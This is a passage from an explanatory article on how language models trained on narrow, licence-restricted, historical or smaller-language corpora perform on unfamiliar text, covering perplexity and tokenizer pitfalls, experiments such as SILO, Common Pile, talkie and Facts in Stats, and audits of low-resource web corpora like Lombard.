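# Out-of-distribution robustness of language models trained on narrow or locally sourced corpora

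## Narrow corpora, unfamiliar inputs and how robustness is measured

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Its developers collect documents into a corpus and use a program called a tokenizer to split them into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the network predicts each token from the tokens before it, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to raise the probability of the actual next token. Only text in the corpus affects the weights during this process, so the model learns whatever helps it predict that text, such as grammar, the names of rivers and the layout of a court ruling.

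The best-known models train on trillions of tokens from the open web, books and program code. Some developers use far less varied text. They may want only text whose owners agreed to its use, or only text from before a certain year, or little other text may exist in their language. A model trained this way can do well on text like its corpus and badly on other text, which users will also give it. Researchers have run a fair number of experiments on how large this loss is and whether developers can avoid it by adapting a broadly trained model to the local language.

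### Ways a corpus can be narrow

A narrow corpus draws its text from few sources, genres, periods or languages. A locally sourced corpus draws its text mainly from one country or language community. A corpus is often both, but it doesn't have to be. A worldwide collection of English physics papers is narrow but not local, while a crawl of every Dutch website would be local and, within Dutch, fairly broad.

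The Dutch model GPT-NL, which the research organisation TNO is building with two partner institutions, shows how restrictions on training data can accumulate. Dutch publishers gave the project the archives of more than 30 national and regional news titles, which contain over 20 billion tokens of a single genre, according to TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025). The openly released part of the training data is restricted by licence. In *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026) assume that a model may legally count as a derivative work of its training text. They therefore exclude everything under a share-alike licence, which might oblige them to release the model on the same terms. This rules out Wikipedia, the main Dutch encyclopedia. As a substitute, they generated Dutch sentences from Wikidata, a database of facts, and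 had a language model paraphrase them. To keep to the public domain, they used only archive documents at least 100 years old, which tilts that material towards the Dutch of a century ago.

The corpus is still large, with 36 billion Dutch tokens that appear in no other pretraining corpus, as well as roughly 207 billion English tokens and 232 billion tokens of code. Open Future's *GPT-NL respects copyright* (2026), a critical analysis from a think tank, says Dutch makes up only about a tenth of the model's training data. It also argues that news archives and public records, however large, can't match the open web's range of subjects and registers.

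Other corpora are narrow in period, sometimes on purpose. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913 to keep knowledge of later events out of the model. Almost 98% of that text comes from one collection of digitised books at Harvard Library, so the corpus is also narrow in source and genre. A corpus can also be narrow in the varieties of a language it covers. *BERnaT* (2025) compares Basque models trained on standard Basque, on more diverse Basque, and on both together.

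A small corpus is usually narrow too, since a language with little digital text tends to have text from few places. Adding more text of the same kind makes the corpus larger but no less narrow. *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) makes this point formally. Ordinary training fits a model to the mixture of text in its corpus, and the model can do poorly on a different mixture "no matter how much data is observed". The paper's example uses perplexity, a measure of misfit defined below, where lower is better. A model trained on restaurant and business reviews from the website Yelp reached a perplexity of 32 on such reviews. A model trained on 10% reviews and 90% news reached 43, because reviews were too small a share of its corpus to have much influence.

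Models trained on a large web corpus, broad by most standards, can still fit some kinds of text very poorly. In *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) at the Allen Institute for AI trained six models with a billion parameters (weights) on about 150 billion tokens each. The models shared a tokenizer but used different corpora, three of which came only from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. One of those three models had a perplexity of 14 on one collection of academic papers and 391,171 on another with overlapping content. The second collection contains large amounts of LaTeX, the typesetting code that mathematicians and physicists use. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that a single set of cleaning filters had removed that kind of text from the web corpus altogether. On some kinds of text, the fit of the web-only models didn't improve steadily during training.

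### Inputs unlike the training text

An input is out of distribution when it differs systematically from the training text. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the general definition, a test distribution that differs from the training distribution, and concedes at once that this is too broad to be useful. It helps to split the differences by kind. Suppose a developer has trained a model on the newspapers of one country and nothing else. These inputs would all be unfamiliar to it:

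- Subject and genre: a page of lecture notes on linear algebra.
- Dialect and spelling: a text message in a regional dialect, full of abbreviations and typing errors.
- Language: a tenant's letter in the language of an immigrant community.
- Period: a ship's log from 1680.
- Task format: an instruction to sort twelve complaints into a table with three columns.

Real inputs mix these, and it takes some care to tell which one does the damage. Luo and colleagues tried to separate subject from style with HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. First they removed the items that needed modern knowledge, which left scenes of cooking, fishing and family life. TypewriterLM's accuracy hardly moved, from 36.1% to 36.2%. Then they had a modern language model rewrite a set of the remaining items in the prose of around 1800. TypewriterLM rose to 40.0%,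 while Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. Had the rewriting simply made the questions easier or harder, both models should have moved the same way. The unfamiliar style was costing the historical model more than the unfamiliar subjects were. (One larger historical model, with a cutoff of 1930, barely responded to the change of style.)

A shift of period also occurs when people use a model on text written after its training data ends. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models trained on Polish from before 1918, summarises earlier work on this problem. That work found that models perform worse on newer text, that greater size alone doesn't fix this, and that further training on newer text recovers only part of the loss.

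*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) points out that it is often hard to tell whether an input is out of distribution for a model trained on a very large corpus, because trillions of tokens probably include something similar. With a narrow corpus, experimenters can know what is missing from the training data. The paper used a model trained from scratch on machine-written children's stories, which should contain no typing errors, and then added errors to the test stories at a controlled rate.

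### Three routes to a local model

A developer who wants a model for one country or language has three main options. Training from scratch starts from random weights and uses only the developer's own corpus. Continued pretraining starts from a broad base model, already pretrained on large, varied and usually English-heavy text, and continues next-token prediction on local text. Fine-tuning alone skips that stage and trains the base model on a much smaller, targeted dataset, often instructions paired with good answers. "Adaptation" covers the last two options.

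*Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments, compares training a model from scratch with adapting an existing one. Training from scratch gives the most control over what goes into the model but can be prohibitively expensive. Adaptation costs far less, and the government still keeps the finished weights, but the base model's original training data usually remains partly unknown. The National Library of Norway and OpenEuroLLM, a European project, have both faced this choice in practice.

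A model trained from scratch can get the breadth it needs for robustness only from its corpus, whereas an adapted model starts with abilities it could not have learned from the local text. The adapted model's robustness then depends on how many of those abilities it keeps after adaptation.

One reason to build such models rather than use commercial ones is that the leading providers are often foreign companies under foreign law, as Lu and colleagues note. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (Bondarenko, Lushnei et al., 2025), a survey of national programmes, lists other reasons, including less reliance on foreign technology, data protection, and fit with local language and culture. Policy writers call the results "sovereign models", which *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim et al., 2025) defines partly by training data that is locally sourced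 or chosen to reflect the country. The National Library of the Netherlands (KB) supplied GPT-NL with out-of-copyright Dutch text because it wants reliable information in Dutch, lawful and traceable sources, and fair payment for authors.

TNO intends GPT-NL for summarising, simplifying and extracting information from documents that users supply. It isn't meant to be a comprehensive source of knowledge, so it needs to store fewer facts. This narrower purpose helps less with robustness, because the model must still process whatever a user supplies, which may be a dialect interview or a spreadsheet.

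### Loss, perplexity and the tokenizer problem

The basic measurement is loss. For each token of a test text, take the probability that the model gave it, take the logarithm and change the sign. A token that the model expected costs little and an unexpected one costs a lot. Write q for the distribution that the new text comes from and p for the model. The average loss on text x from q then splits into two parts:

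average loss = E[−log p(x)] = E[−log q(x)] + E[log q(x) − log p(x)] = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

H(q) is the entropy of the text, a measure of how unpredictable it is. Even a perfect model's loss would include it, and it is higher for lively conversation than for standard contracts. KL(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from using p when the text follows q. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the model matches the text's distribution exactly.

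The same formula explains why training on a narrow corpus leaves gaps. With the distribution of the corpus in place of q, training can't change the entropy and can only shrink the divergence, averaged over text from that corpus. A kind of text that makes up a millionth of the corpus has a millionth of the weight in that average, so how the model handles it depends on what carries over from the rest of the corpus.

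Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the average loss equals that of a model that spreads its probability evenly over 20 possible next tokens at every step.

Perplexity is usually calculated per token, so it depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. Suppose two models assign the same total probability to a 1,000-byte passage, giving each a total loss of 800 (in natural-logarithm units). If the first model's tokenizer splits the passage into 200 tokens, its loss is 4.0 per token and its perplexity is about 55. If the second model's tokenizer produces 320 tokens, its loss is 2.5 per token and its perplexity is about 12. The second model appears far better, even though both predict the passage equally well. This problem comes up constantly with local models because tokenizers designed for English tend to split other languages into many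 short pieces, which lowers perplexity without improving prediction.

The usual remedy is to divide by the text's length in characters or bytes. In bits per byte, both models in the example score 1.15. This measure still depends somewhat on the tokenizer, although *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) recommends it as tokenizer-independent. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) scored untrained models that assign equal probability to every token. These models would tie if the measure were neutral, but two published tokenizers with vocabularies of the same size differed by 0.88 bits per byte, because a tokenizer whose pieces match common phrases gives a model a better score even before training. Magnusson and colleagues prefer to give all models the same tokenizer where possible, and use bits per byte where it isn't.

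Bits per byte also can't be compared across languages. *A Bit of a Problem* (2024) explains that the standard text encoding uses one byte for a plain Latin letter and two or more for every character of a non-Latin script, and that languages need different numbers of characters to express the same content. A score of 0.9 in Greek therefore doesn't represent the same performance as 0.9 in English, and scores are comparable only between models tested on the same text.

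A low loss also does not guarantee skill. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared models that shared a network design and training documents but used 85 different tokenizers. Bits per byte correlated only weakly with test scores, from +0.02 on a grammar test to −0.30 on school mathematics, where a strong correlation would be near −1. Noise explains some of this weakness, because the models' scores differed by little more than repeated runs of one model would. The result is still a reason to look at task accuracy alongside loss.

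### The robustness gap

The robustness gap is the drop in performance from familiar to unfamiliar inputs, judged against a broadly trained reference model. The comparison with the reference model is the most important part of this definition, as an example with invented numbers shows. In the example, a narrow model has trained only on newspapers and a broad one on all sorts of text. The figures are losses in bits per byte on text that neither model has trained on.

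| Test text | Narrow model | Broad model |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper articles | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Forum posts in dialect | 1.30 | 1.05 |
| Standard rental contracts | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The narrow model's loss alone can be a misleading measure of robustness, because some texts are harder to predict than others for any model. Its loss is 0.50 higher on the dialect forum posts than on news, but the posts may just be harder to predict, and the broad model's loss also rises, by 0.20. The entropy of each text is the same for both models, so subtracting one rise from the other cancels the entropies and leaves 0.30, the amount by which the narrow model's divergence grew more than the broad model's. This difference is larger for the contracts, at 0.35, even though the narrow model's loss is the same on them as on news. The contracts are so formulaic that the broad model's loss falls by 0.35, while the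 narrow model's does not fall at all.

The losses themselves still matter. A very poor model with a loss of 1.60 on both newspapers and forum posts would have no raw gap on the dialect, so it would rank ahead of both models in the table if one looked only at the gap. Also, 0.05 of the narrow model's 0.30 comes from being slightly better on newspapers, which is not a fault.

A reference model approximates the true entropy of the text, which nobody can observe. Oren and colleagues used an approximation that takes less compute. They estimated the entropy of each topic with a simple model of word pairs and subtracted it from the loss. Without this correction, their training method concentrated on long news stories, which are hard for any model, and neglected easier topics on which the model could improve more.

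Luo and colleagues compared historical models with a modern one to test how well they predict events after their training period. They collected 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines and measured the bits per byte that each model needed for each event's description and year. For the historical models, the figure began to climb around the end of their training period and settled at a higher level. This is unlikely to be because modern events are harder to describe, since the figure for Llama-3.1-8B, the modern model, stayed flat over the same three centuries and even fell slightly towards the present.

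Llama had probably trained on accounts of all those events, as this comparison requires. In other comparisons, a reference model that has trained on the test text itself is a problem, because its loss is too low and makes the narrow model's gap look too wide. The historical model's lower loss on events before 1913 also didn't mean it could reliably recall facts about them. When asked about 576 of those events, the best version of TypewriterLM gave the right year and some other correct detail for 6.2%.

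## What a model loses when whole kinds of text are missing

A model for a smaller language usually has less training text and fewer kinds of text than a broad English model, as well as a different tokenizer, and the effects of these differences are hard to separate in a test score. Experiments within English separate them better, because a developer can leave out whole genres, or a whole century, and still have billions of tokens. Several groups have done this for reasons that had little to do with robustness, some to avoid copyright disputes and others to build a model with no knowledge of the modern world.

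### A model trained mostly on law

The first clear measurement of this loss came from work on copyright. In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) built three corpora from mostly English text that they judged legally safe to train on. The strictest contains only public-domain text. Its 31 billion tokens are 86% legal documents, 9% old books and less than 1% news. The second adds permissively licensed code, plus some technical chat and mathematics exercises, for a total of 100 billion tokens, 59% of them code. The broadest also includes text whose authors ask for credit, mainly scientific papers, question-and-answer forums and Wikipedia, and has 228 billion tokens.

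Min and colleagues trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on each corpus. They compared all three with Pythia, a model of about the same size and training budget. Pythia's corpus, the Pile, is much more varied, and a quarter of it comes from general web pages. The four models share a tokenizer, so their perplexities are comparable. These are some of the results on 14 kinds of test text (lower is better):

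| Test text | Law-heavy model | Code-heavy model | Broadest SILO model | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court opinions | 5.3 | 5.7 | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| Out-of-copyright books | 15.2 | 12.5 | 14.1 | 13.1 |
| Program code | 13.5 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia | 28.9 | 20.3 | 11.3 | 9.1 |
| News | 34.0 | 23.3 | 21.2 | 12.0 |
| Company emails | 18.6 | 13.2 | 13.5 | 6.9 |
| Amazon product reviews | 81.1 | 34.8 | 37.0 | 22.9 |
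| Average of all 14 | 29.1 | 17.3 | 16.0 | 11.4 |

The law-heavy model is slightly better than Pythia on court opinions, but its perplexity on product reviews is three and a half times Pythia's. Its loss per token (the logarithm of its perplexity) rises by 2.73 from court opinions to product reviews, while Pythia's rises by 1.41. The difference, a robustness gap of 1.32 per token, is very large.

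Pythia's relative advantage over the code-heavy model was larger on text that was less similar to Min and colleagues' corpus. They measured how many words and word pairs each kind of test text shared with the most similar part of the corpus, and this overlap had a correlation of −0.72 with Pythia's advantage.

The three corpora differ in size as well as variety, which complicates the comparison. When Min and colleagues removed the source code from the middle corpus but kept the chat and mathematics, perplexity rose from 19.7 to 26.5 on Wikipedia and from 21.3 to 28.8 on news. (These figures come from a separate validation set, so they differ slightly from the table.) Source code looks nothing like a news article, and Min and colleagues think it helped largely because it made the corpus so much bigger. If so, part of the law-heavy model's weakness is due to a shortage of text.

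But size doesn't explain everything either. The broadest corpus is more than twice as large as the code-heavy one, with another 129 billion tokens of papers, forums and encyclopedia articles. Perplexity on Wikipedia, which is part of the added text, fell from 20.3 to 11.3. On company emails and product reviews, it rose slightly. The added text didn't help there, presumably because it contains so little that resembles an email or a review.

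### Looking up the missing text

Min and colleagues then tried to repair the code-heavy model without training it any further. They added a datastore, a searchable collection of text that the model consults while it makes predictions. The method is known as a nearest-neighbour language model, and it works like this:

1. Take text of the missing kind, such as news articles, and run the finished model over it. At every position, save the model's internal summary of the preceding text, which is a list of 2,048 numbers from its last layer. Next to it, save the token that actually came next.
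2. When the model has to continue a new article, compute the same kind of summary for the text so far. Search the datastore for the saved summaries closest to it.
3. Let each of these neighbours vote for the token that followed it, with more weight for closer neighbours. The votes add up to a probability distribution over next tokens.
4. Mix this distribution with the model's own: P(next token) = λ · P_model + (1 − λ) · P_neighbours, where λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

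In one example, the model has to continue a sentence from a Harry Potter novel about a mass breakout, and the next word is the name of the place. The closest match in the datastore is a sentence from an earlier book in which a character recalls being sent to the wizards' prison, and the next token there is the prison's name, Azkaban. This match lets the model predict the name without any change to its weights.

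The datastore lowered average perplexity from 19.0 to 12.0 across eight kinds of text from outside the training corpus. This closed about 90% of the gap with Pythia, which averaged 11.3. On ten classification tasks, most of which asked whether a review was positive or negative, average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 71.1%, about the same as Pythia's 70.8%.

The 90% average is somewhat inflated by three domains where the model with a datastore outperformed Pythia. On news, its perplexity fell from 23.3 to 8.0, far below Pythia's 12.0, and it also ended up below Pythia's on emails and clinical notes. On a collection of mostly copyrighted books, it fell only from 19.3 to 17.4, compared with Pythia's 12.6. Counting news, emails and clinical notes as closing exactly 100% of the gap lowers the average to about 72%. Pythia also improves when given its own datastore.

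A bigger limitation is that each kind of test text had its own datastore of exactly that kind of text. Without a datastore, the code-heavy model's perplexity on the Harry Potter books averaged 17.4. A datastore with a billion tokens of other books lowered it only to 16.5. When the datastore also included the other six novels in the series, it fell to 12.9. So a developer needs to know in advance what kind of text is missing and have a supply of it. Searching the datastore also makes the model considerably slower.

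Min and colleagues also tried the simpler and more common kind of retrieval, which puts a relevant passage in the prompt, but it closed only 27% of the gap. To find out why, they replaced parts of the system with Pythia. Using Pythia for the model's own predictions helped a lot, while using it to compute the search summaries helped only a little. The narrow model was therefore fairly good at matching similar pieces of unfamiliar text but bad at predicting how they would continue. A passage in the prompt affects the output only through those predictions, whereas the neighbours' votes affect it directly.

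### What larger open corpora changed

Openly licensed corpora have grown a great deal since then. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, gathered about eight terabytes of openly licensed and public-domain text from 30 sources, roughly nine times as much as SILO's corpus. They then ran the comparison that SILO lacked. They trained identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each of several corpora, so the amount of training was the same for all of them. The figures are accuracies in percent:

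| Training corpus | HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | PIQA (practical know-how) | ARC (school science) | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL3M (almost all government documents) | 29.9 | 58.2 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
| SILO's corpus | 33.8 | 59.4 | 33.1 | 37.3 |
| Common Pile | 39.9 | 65.8 | 38.0 | 40.8 |
| The Pile | 35.8 | 66.8 | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| FineWeb (filtered web pages) | 48.2 | 73.4 | 38.0 | 43.7 |

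The kind of text clearly affects scores even when the amount of training is fixed. The model trained on government documents scores lowest on every test in the table. The model trained on the Common Pile scores higher than the one trained on SILO's corpus on every test and matches the FineWeb model on school science, but it scores about eight points below the FineWeb model on both everyday scenes and practical know-how.

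The same pattern held at a larger scale. Kandpal and colleagues trained Comma, a model with 7 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens of this text. They compared it with five models of the same size and training length whose training data wasn't restricted to openly licensed text. Averaged over 11 tests, Comma about matched the best of them, scoring 54.7 against 54.5. It did much better on programming, solving 36.5% of the problems in a standard test within ten attempts, against 11.1% to 27.6% for the others. It did worse than all of them on HellaSwag (62.6 against 70.3 to 77.6) and PIQA (70.8 against 76.0 to 78.0).

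More training barely helped with the everyday scenes in HellaSwag. A second Comma model, trained for twice as long, scored only 64.4, though this isn't a clean test because the longer run repeated some sources up to 16 times. Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, scored 77.0 on HellaSwag, no better than the best of the five web-trained models, which had a thirty-sixth of the training. Qwen3 8B also scored 77.0 on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, but that web-trained model scored only 30.2. Exam scores keep improving with more training, while HellaSwag scores seem to depend more on having the right kind of text.

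Kandpal and colleagues point to earlier work that found HellaSwag scores depend most on personal blogs, tutorials, hobbies and sports. Little of that carries an open licence. Research papers from a single collection make up 27% of Comma's training mixture, while news makes up 0.038% and a recipe site 0.012%. People put open licences on papers and software as a matter of course, and hardly anyone does it for an account of how they fixed a bicycle. (A Norwegian experiment on copyrighted text, which belongs with the comparison of training from scratch and adaptation, looks at a similar restriction in a smaller language.)

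Training on openly licensed text no longer lowers a model's average performance much, at least at this budget. The remaining loss is concentrated in topics from everyday life, which many users write about.

### Leaving out the last century

A cutoff date on training text removes subjects, vocabulary and genres at once. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The text comes from books, newspapers, magazines, scientific journals, patents and court cases, so it is fairly varied for its period. For comparison, they trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb with the same architecture and amount of computation.

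On tests of basic language understanding and arithmetic, talkie did about as well as its twin, but it did worse on tests of knowledge. The knowledge comparison is partly unfair because talkie's training text ends in 1930, so it could not have learned the answers to questions about television. When Levine and colleagues removed the questions that would have made no sense in 1930, the gap shrank by roughly half.

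They suspect that the other half comes from differences in subject matter and poor scans. The two corpora cover different subjects even where both could cover the same ones, so the team warns users on its code account, talkie-lm, against attributing every difference between the twins to the period of their training text. Optical character recognition (OCR) software also had to convert every page from before 1931 from an image into text, and the results can be terrible. In the team's sample from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, the Emerald City ends up as "Emerald Cit4".

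Levine and colleagues measured the effect of transcription quality by training models on the same old texts in different transcriptions. Averaged over 63 tests, a model trained on raw output from conventional OCR had only 30% of the learning efficiency of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. This effect is large and separate from that of missing kinds of text. It could account for a good part of what remains of talkie's gap, but Levine and colleagues haven't yet retrained talkie on better transcriptions to settle the question. The same problem affects any national corpus that relies on digitised archives, so if a model trained on one does badly on modern text, transcription errors may be part of the reason.

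Some later text got past the date filter, so talkie can describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and some details of the Second World War. Leaks like these make the gap look a little smaller than it is.

Levine and colleagues also tested talkie on Python programming, a task far from its training text. They put a few example programs in the prompt and let the model try each problem 100 times. This tests in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to the weights. Models trained on old text did far worse than their modern counterparts, which had seen code in training, but the old-text models slowly improved with scale. All their correct answers were either simple one-line programs or small changes to one of the examples. In one case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet,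 and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that the model understands inverse functions. They may be right, but with 100 attempts per problem, a model that copies an example with small changes will sometimes get the answer by luck. The test shows that a model can make some use of examples in a format it has never seen, but not that examples can replace the missing text.

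TypewriterLM, the 1913 model, has a much narrower corpus than talkie, nearly all of it books. Luo and colleagues tested both. TypewriterLM scored 36.1% on HellaSwag and 43.3% on the easier set of ARC questions, while talkie scored 49.8% and 55.8%. The gap may not come from talkie's newspapers and patents, because talkie also has nearly twice as many parameters and was trained on nearly twice as many tokens. A comparison with GPT-2 XL, a web-trained model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters, is more informative. It scored 48.8% on HellaSwag, about the same as talkie, which is eight times its size. On the harder ARC questions, TypewriterLM scored 27.9% and GPT-2 XL 28.2%. Luo and colleagues count this in TypewriterLM's favour, but random guessing gets about 25%, so these scores are very weak evidence about either model.

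The web-trained model is the broad reference in all these comparisons. But the web is mostly recent, so a web corpus is itself narrow in period, and questions about the past can reveal this. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 866 questions about the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930, with answers taken from diaries, textbooks, trial records and other texts of the time. Each question has a setting, such as an American encyclopedia from 1897. A model passes if it gives the genuine answer a higher probability than several wrong or anachronistic ones.

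On questions with a missing phrase or sentence, talkie chose the correct answer 39.5% of the time and its modern twin 18.2%. On questions of knowledge and inference, talkie scored 44.0% and the twin 34.1%. The twin has the robustness gap on these questions. Underwood and colleagues explain that many of the answers are long enough for style to determine which one a model chooses, and a model trained on modern text assigns higher probability to modern-sounding answers.

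They also fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B, a broadly trained model, on text from the period. Its score on the missing-text questions rose from 8.6% to 36.2%, close to talkie's, while its score on knowledge and inference fell from 37.0% to 34.4%. Fine-tuning thus gave Qwen most of the period style that talkie learned by training only on period text.

The ranking changes completely when models have to write their own answers and another model grades them. On knowledge and inference, the chat version of talkie got 22.6% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 96.1%. On tasks like composing a passage for a magazine of the time, talkie got 32.9%, which was more than the 26.0% of GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model of 2024, but less than half of GPT-6 Astra's 71.4%. These commercial models have had far more training of every kind and can reason at length before they answer, so breadth of text is only one of their advantages.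 Still, a corpus that matched the subject of the test about as well as any could was not nearly enough to make talkie the best writer of 1880s prose.

### Facts in unfamiliar surroundings

Comparisons between whole corpora show how much a model loses, but not what goes wrong inside it. *Facts in Stats* (Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2025) studies this with an artificial language simple enough to control completely. The language has 100 facts, each a pair of symbols, a and b, where b must appear later if a appears. It also has ten templates, each with a statistical rule for producing filler symbols and two slots for the fact. Roughly, a fact is like a country and its capital, and the templates are like ten genres in which someone could mention them.

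The experimenters varied the diversity level, the share of templates in which each fact appeared during training. At 0.1 the model saw each fact in only one of the ten templates, and at 0.9 it saw each fact in nine. They then gave the model the first half of a sequence that placed a known fact in a template where that fact had never appeared, and checked whether the model completed the sequence correctly.

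Each fact and each template, which stands in for a genre, appears about equally often in the training data at every diversity level, and only the combinations change. The design therefore avoids the problem of size that complicates the SILO results.

Every model eventually learned to recall the facts perfectly in familiar templates. Recall in unfamiliar templates depended on whether slot positions varied. When all the templates had their slots in the same place, position was a strong enough cue, and low diversity only slightly delayed learning. When slot positions varied, models at diversity levels of 0.1 and 0.2 made severe errors that further training did little to fix. Their recall in familiar templates stayed nearly perfect, so testing only on familiar text would not have revealed the problem.

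A drawback of diversity is that models take longer to learn a fact when it appears in many different contexts. After 3,000 training steps, models trained on moderately diverse data did best on unfamiliar templates. By 16,000 steps, those trained on the most diverse data had caught up. If real language models behave the same way, a developer who compares a varied corpus with a narrower one in a short trial run could easily pick the wrong one.

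Behnia and colleagues tested whether retraining only the output layer on a little varied data could repair a low-diversity model. The output layer is the last layer of a language model, and it turns the model's internal summary of the text into a probability for each possible next token. They took a model trained at diversity 0.1, froze everything else, and retrained the output layer from scratch on data with diversity 0.9. Performance hardly improved. The output layer can only use what is in the summary, and the low-diversity model had not learned to represent a fact separately from the template around it.

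The reverse experiment worked perfectly. With the frozen body of a high-diversity model, an output layer trained only on low-diversity data could recall facts in unfamiliar templates. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to adapt a broad model with narrow data, but it depended on the freezing. When Behnia and colleagues let the low-diversity data change the rest of the model as well, performance dropped. (Researchers call this kind of damage feature distortion, and it also turns up in continued training on a single language.)

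They also transplanted individual parts from a high-diversity model into models that then trained on low-diversity data. This restored recall of facts only when they transplanted the output layer together with either the token embeddings, which represent each symbol as it enters the model, or the attention patterns, which determine which earlier symbols the model draws on. A small model can hold a solution that works in every template and fits the low-diversity data as well as any other, but training on that data doesn't lead to it.

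This appears to conflict with SILO, where the narrow model's internal summaries were good enough to find useful neighbours in unfamiliar text. Two differences probably explain this. First, SILO's code-heavy corpus contained 100 billion tokens of law, code, chat and old books, so it was far more varied than a corpus with one template per fact. Second, the datastore only needs similar passages to have similar summaries, and a large store of the right genre often contains a very similar passage. Recalling a fact in a genre where it has never appeared is harder, because the model must represent the fact independently of the genre.

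The artificial models are tiny, with four layers and only three filler symbols in most runs, so there is little reason to expect a threshold like 0.2 to hold for a real corpus. But a model trained on a real corpus could plausibly fail in the same way. A politician's name might appear thousands of times in a country's newspapers, always in the same few kinds of sentence, and a model trained on those newspapers might still fail to connect the name with the right party when a user asks about it in a text message.

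## Genre, dialect and spelling gaps in smaller-language corpora

The developers of SILO and talkie chose which English text to leave out and could have put it back. Developers working in most other languages don't have that choice. They use what is online, which is often a Bible translation, a small Wikipedia and many pages that are actually in another language.

### What the corpora contain

*FineWeb2* (2025) sorts Common Crawl web pages into 1,868 non-English combinations of language and script. Only 203 of these corpora have at least 10,000 documents, and about a third have no more than 100. In 1,320 of them, about 70%, more than half of the documents came from sites connected with the Bible or Wikipedia.

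Some of this narrowness may come from how web pages are sorted by language. A program called a language identifier guesses the language of each page, and for many small languages the only clean text available to train it was the Bible. An identifier trained that way could easily miss a forum thread in the same language, so web text in these languages may be somewhat more varied than the corpora.

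Religious text is available in some languages that have almost no other text. One collection of Bible translations covers over 1,000 languages, according to *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Tangkhul–English* (2026), and a collection of Jehovah's Witnesses publications covers over 300. The first 31,000 or so rows of the Tangkhul project's own corpus are Bible verses, and stories and conversation come only after them. Many languages have only part of the Bible. In August 2025, 2,574 languages had a complete New Testament and 776 had a complete Old Testament, according to figures cited in *Context Volume Drives Performance* (Setiawan, Merx and Lau, 2026).

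Language identifiers also mislabel some pages from larger related languages as belonging to the smaller one. Suppose the web has a million pages in a large language and a thousand in a small relative, and the identifier labels 99% of each correctly. The small language's corpus will then contain 990 of its own pages and 10,000 pages of the large language. About 91% of the corpus is in the wrong language, even though the identifier would score 99% on a balanced test.

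The *FineWeb2* team found contamination from other languages above 90% in some corpora. To reduce it, they listed words that are common in one language and rare in others, and dropped documents that contained none of them. The lists were too strict for some languages, such as English-based pidgins, so the team kept documents that failed this test if their web address indicated the right language. This filtering probably narrows a corpus, because text in dialect or with careless spelling is less likely to contain the listed words.

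Later audits followed the approach of *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), which labelled 100 random examples from each of 205 language corpora in five public datasets. The labels, such as correct, boilerplate and wrong language, were simple enough for people who didn't speak the language to use. In two collections of paired translations, fewer than half of the examples were correct for most language pairs, and some pairs had no correct examples.

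Newer collections are better for some languages. For *HPLT 3.0* (2025), another large web collection, native or fluent speakers read samples of documents in 23 languages. They found few documents in the wrong language, except in the Bosnian set, which was mostly Serbian, and the Asturian set, which often contained Spanish. But the team could only check languages for which it had annotators.

Lombard, which about 3.5 million people speak in northern Italy and southern Switzerland, looks much worse. Signoroni and Rychlý (2026), in *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, used the labelling scheme of Kreutzer and colleagues on every Lombard corpus they could find. A native speaker judged 100 examples from each. These are the results for four of the web collections:

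| Corpus | Examples | Usable | Boilerplate | Wrong language, wrong translation or noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB (pairs with English) | 8,725,803 | 1% | 0% | 99% |
| *HPLT 3.0* | 1,608,399 | 12% | 1% | 87% |
| Glot500 | 342,156 | 45% | 23% | 32% |
| CulturaX | 4,793 | 7% | 93% | 0% |

The HPLT corpus is nearly five times the size of Glot500, but if the samples are representative, it contains about 190,000 usable examples and Glot500 about 150,000. These figures are rough, because with a sample of 100, a result of 12% is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 7% to 20%. Much of the HPLT text is in neighbouring languages such as Romansh, Ladin and Piedmontese. Signoroni and Rychlý consider HPLT practically unusable until someone can separate the good text automatically.

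Nearly all the boilerplate in CulturaX consists of short Wikipedia articles about towns and public transport stations, written by bots. The problem extends far beyond Lombard. In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024) ran every Wikipedia except the English one through filters that developers normally use on messy web pages. The filters deleted exact copies, near-copies and characters from the wrong script. They removed 29% of articles but only 12% of characters, so most of the deleted articles must have been short.

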